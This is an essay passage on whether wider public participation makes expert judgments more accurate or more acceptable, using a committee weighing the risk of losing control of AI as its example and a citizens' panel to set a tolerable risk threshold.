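People who want wider participation often claim both that it leads to more accurate judgments and that it makes decisions more acceptable. Funtowicz and Ravetz make both claims. They say that the success of costly plans for rising seas will depend on public agreement, but they also insist that extended peer communities make science more effective, and that they aren't just expressing a general wish for more democracy.

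Whether participation improves accuracy depends on what the new participants know. The farm workers knew something important that the advisers had missed. But the public forecast less accurately than the experts in the 2022 extinction tournament, and changing a question's format can greatly alter people's estimates of extinction risk. Averaging a thousand such answers wouldn't give the committee a better number for question 4. The committee would probably gain more from a few people who could challenge an assumption that all its specialists share. Collins and Evans cite a European Union workshop whose participants stressed that democratizing expertise doesn't mean majority voting in science.

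The case that participation makes decisions more acceptable is stronger, at least when people believe the organizers listened. Participation could also help meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions to the people who bear them. But a popular decision can still be a mistake, as when Shell gave in to protests over the Brent Spar. Participation also isn't always necessary. Collins and Evans point out that small groups of specialists set interest rates in Britain and the United States with little public pressure for a more participatory process.

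The committee could use a citizens' panel to decide how much risk is too much. Suppose the panel concludes that no benefit from AI would justify more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing control of it. The two alignment researchers' estimates, 1 percent and 70 percent, are both above that limit, so on either estimate the committee should look for ways to reduce the risk. If the panel accepted a 5 percent chance instead, the committee would still need to know which researcher was closer to the truth.
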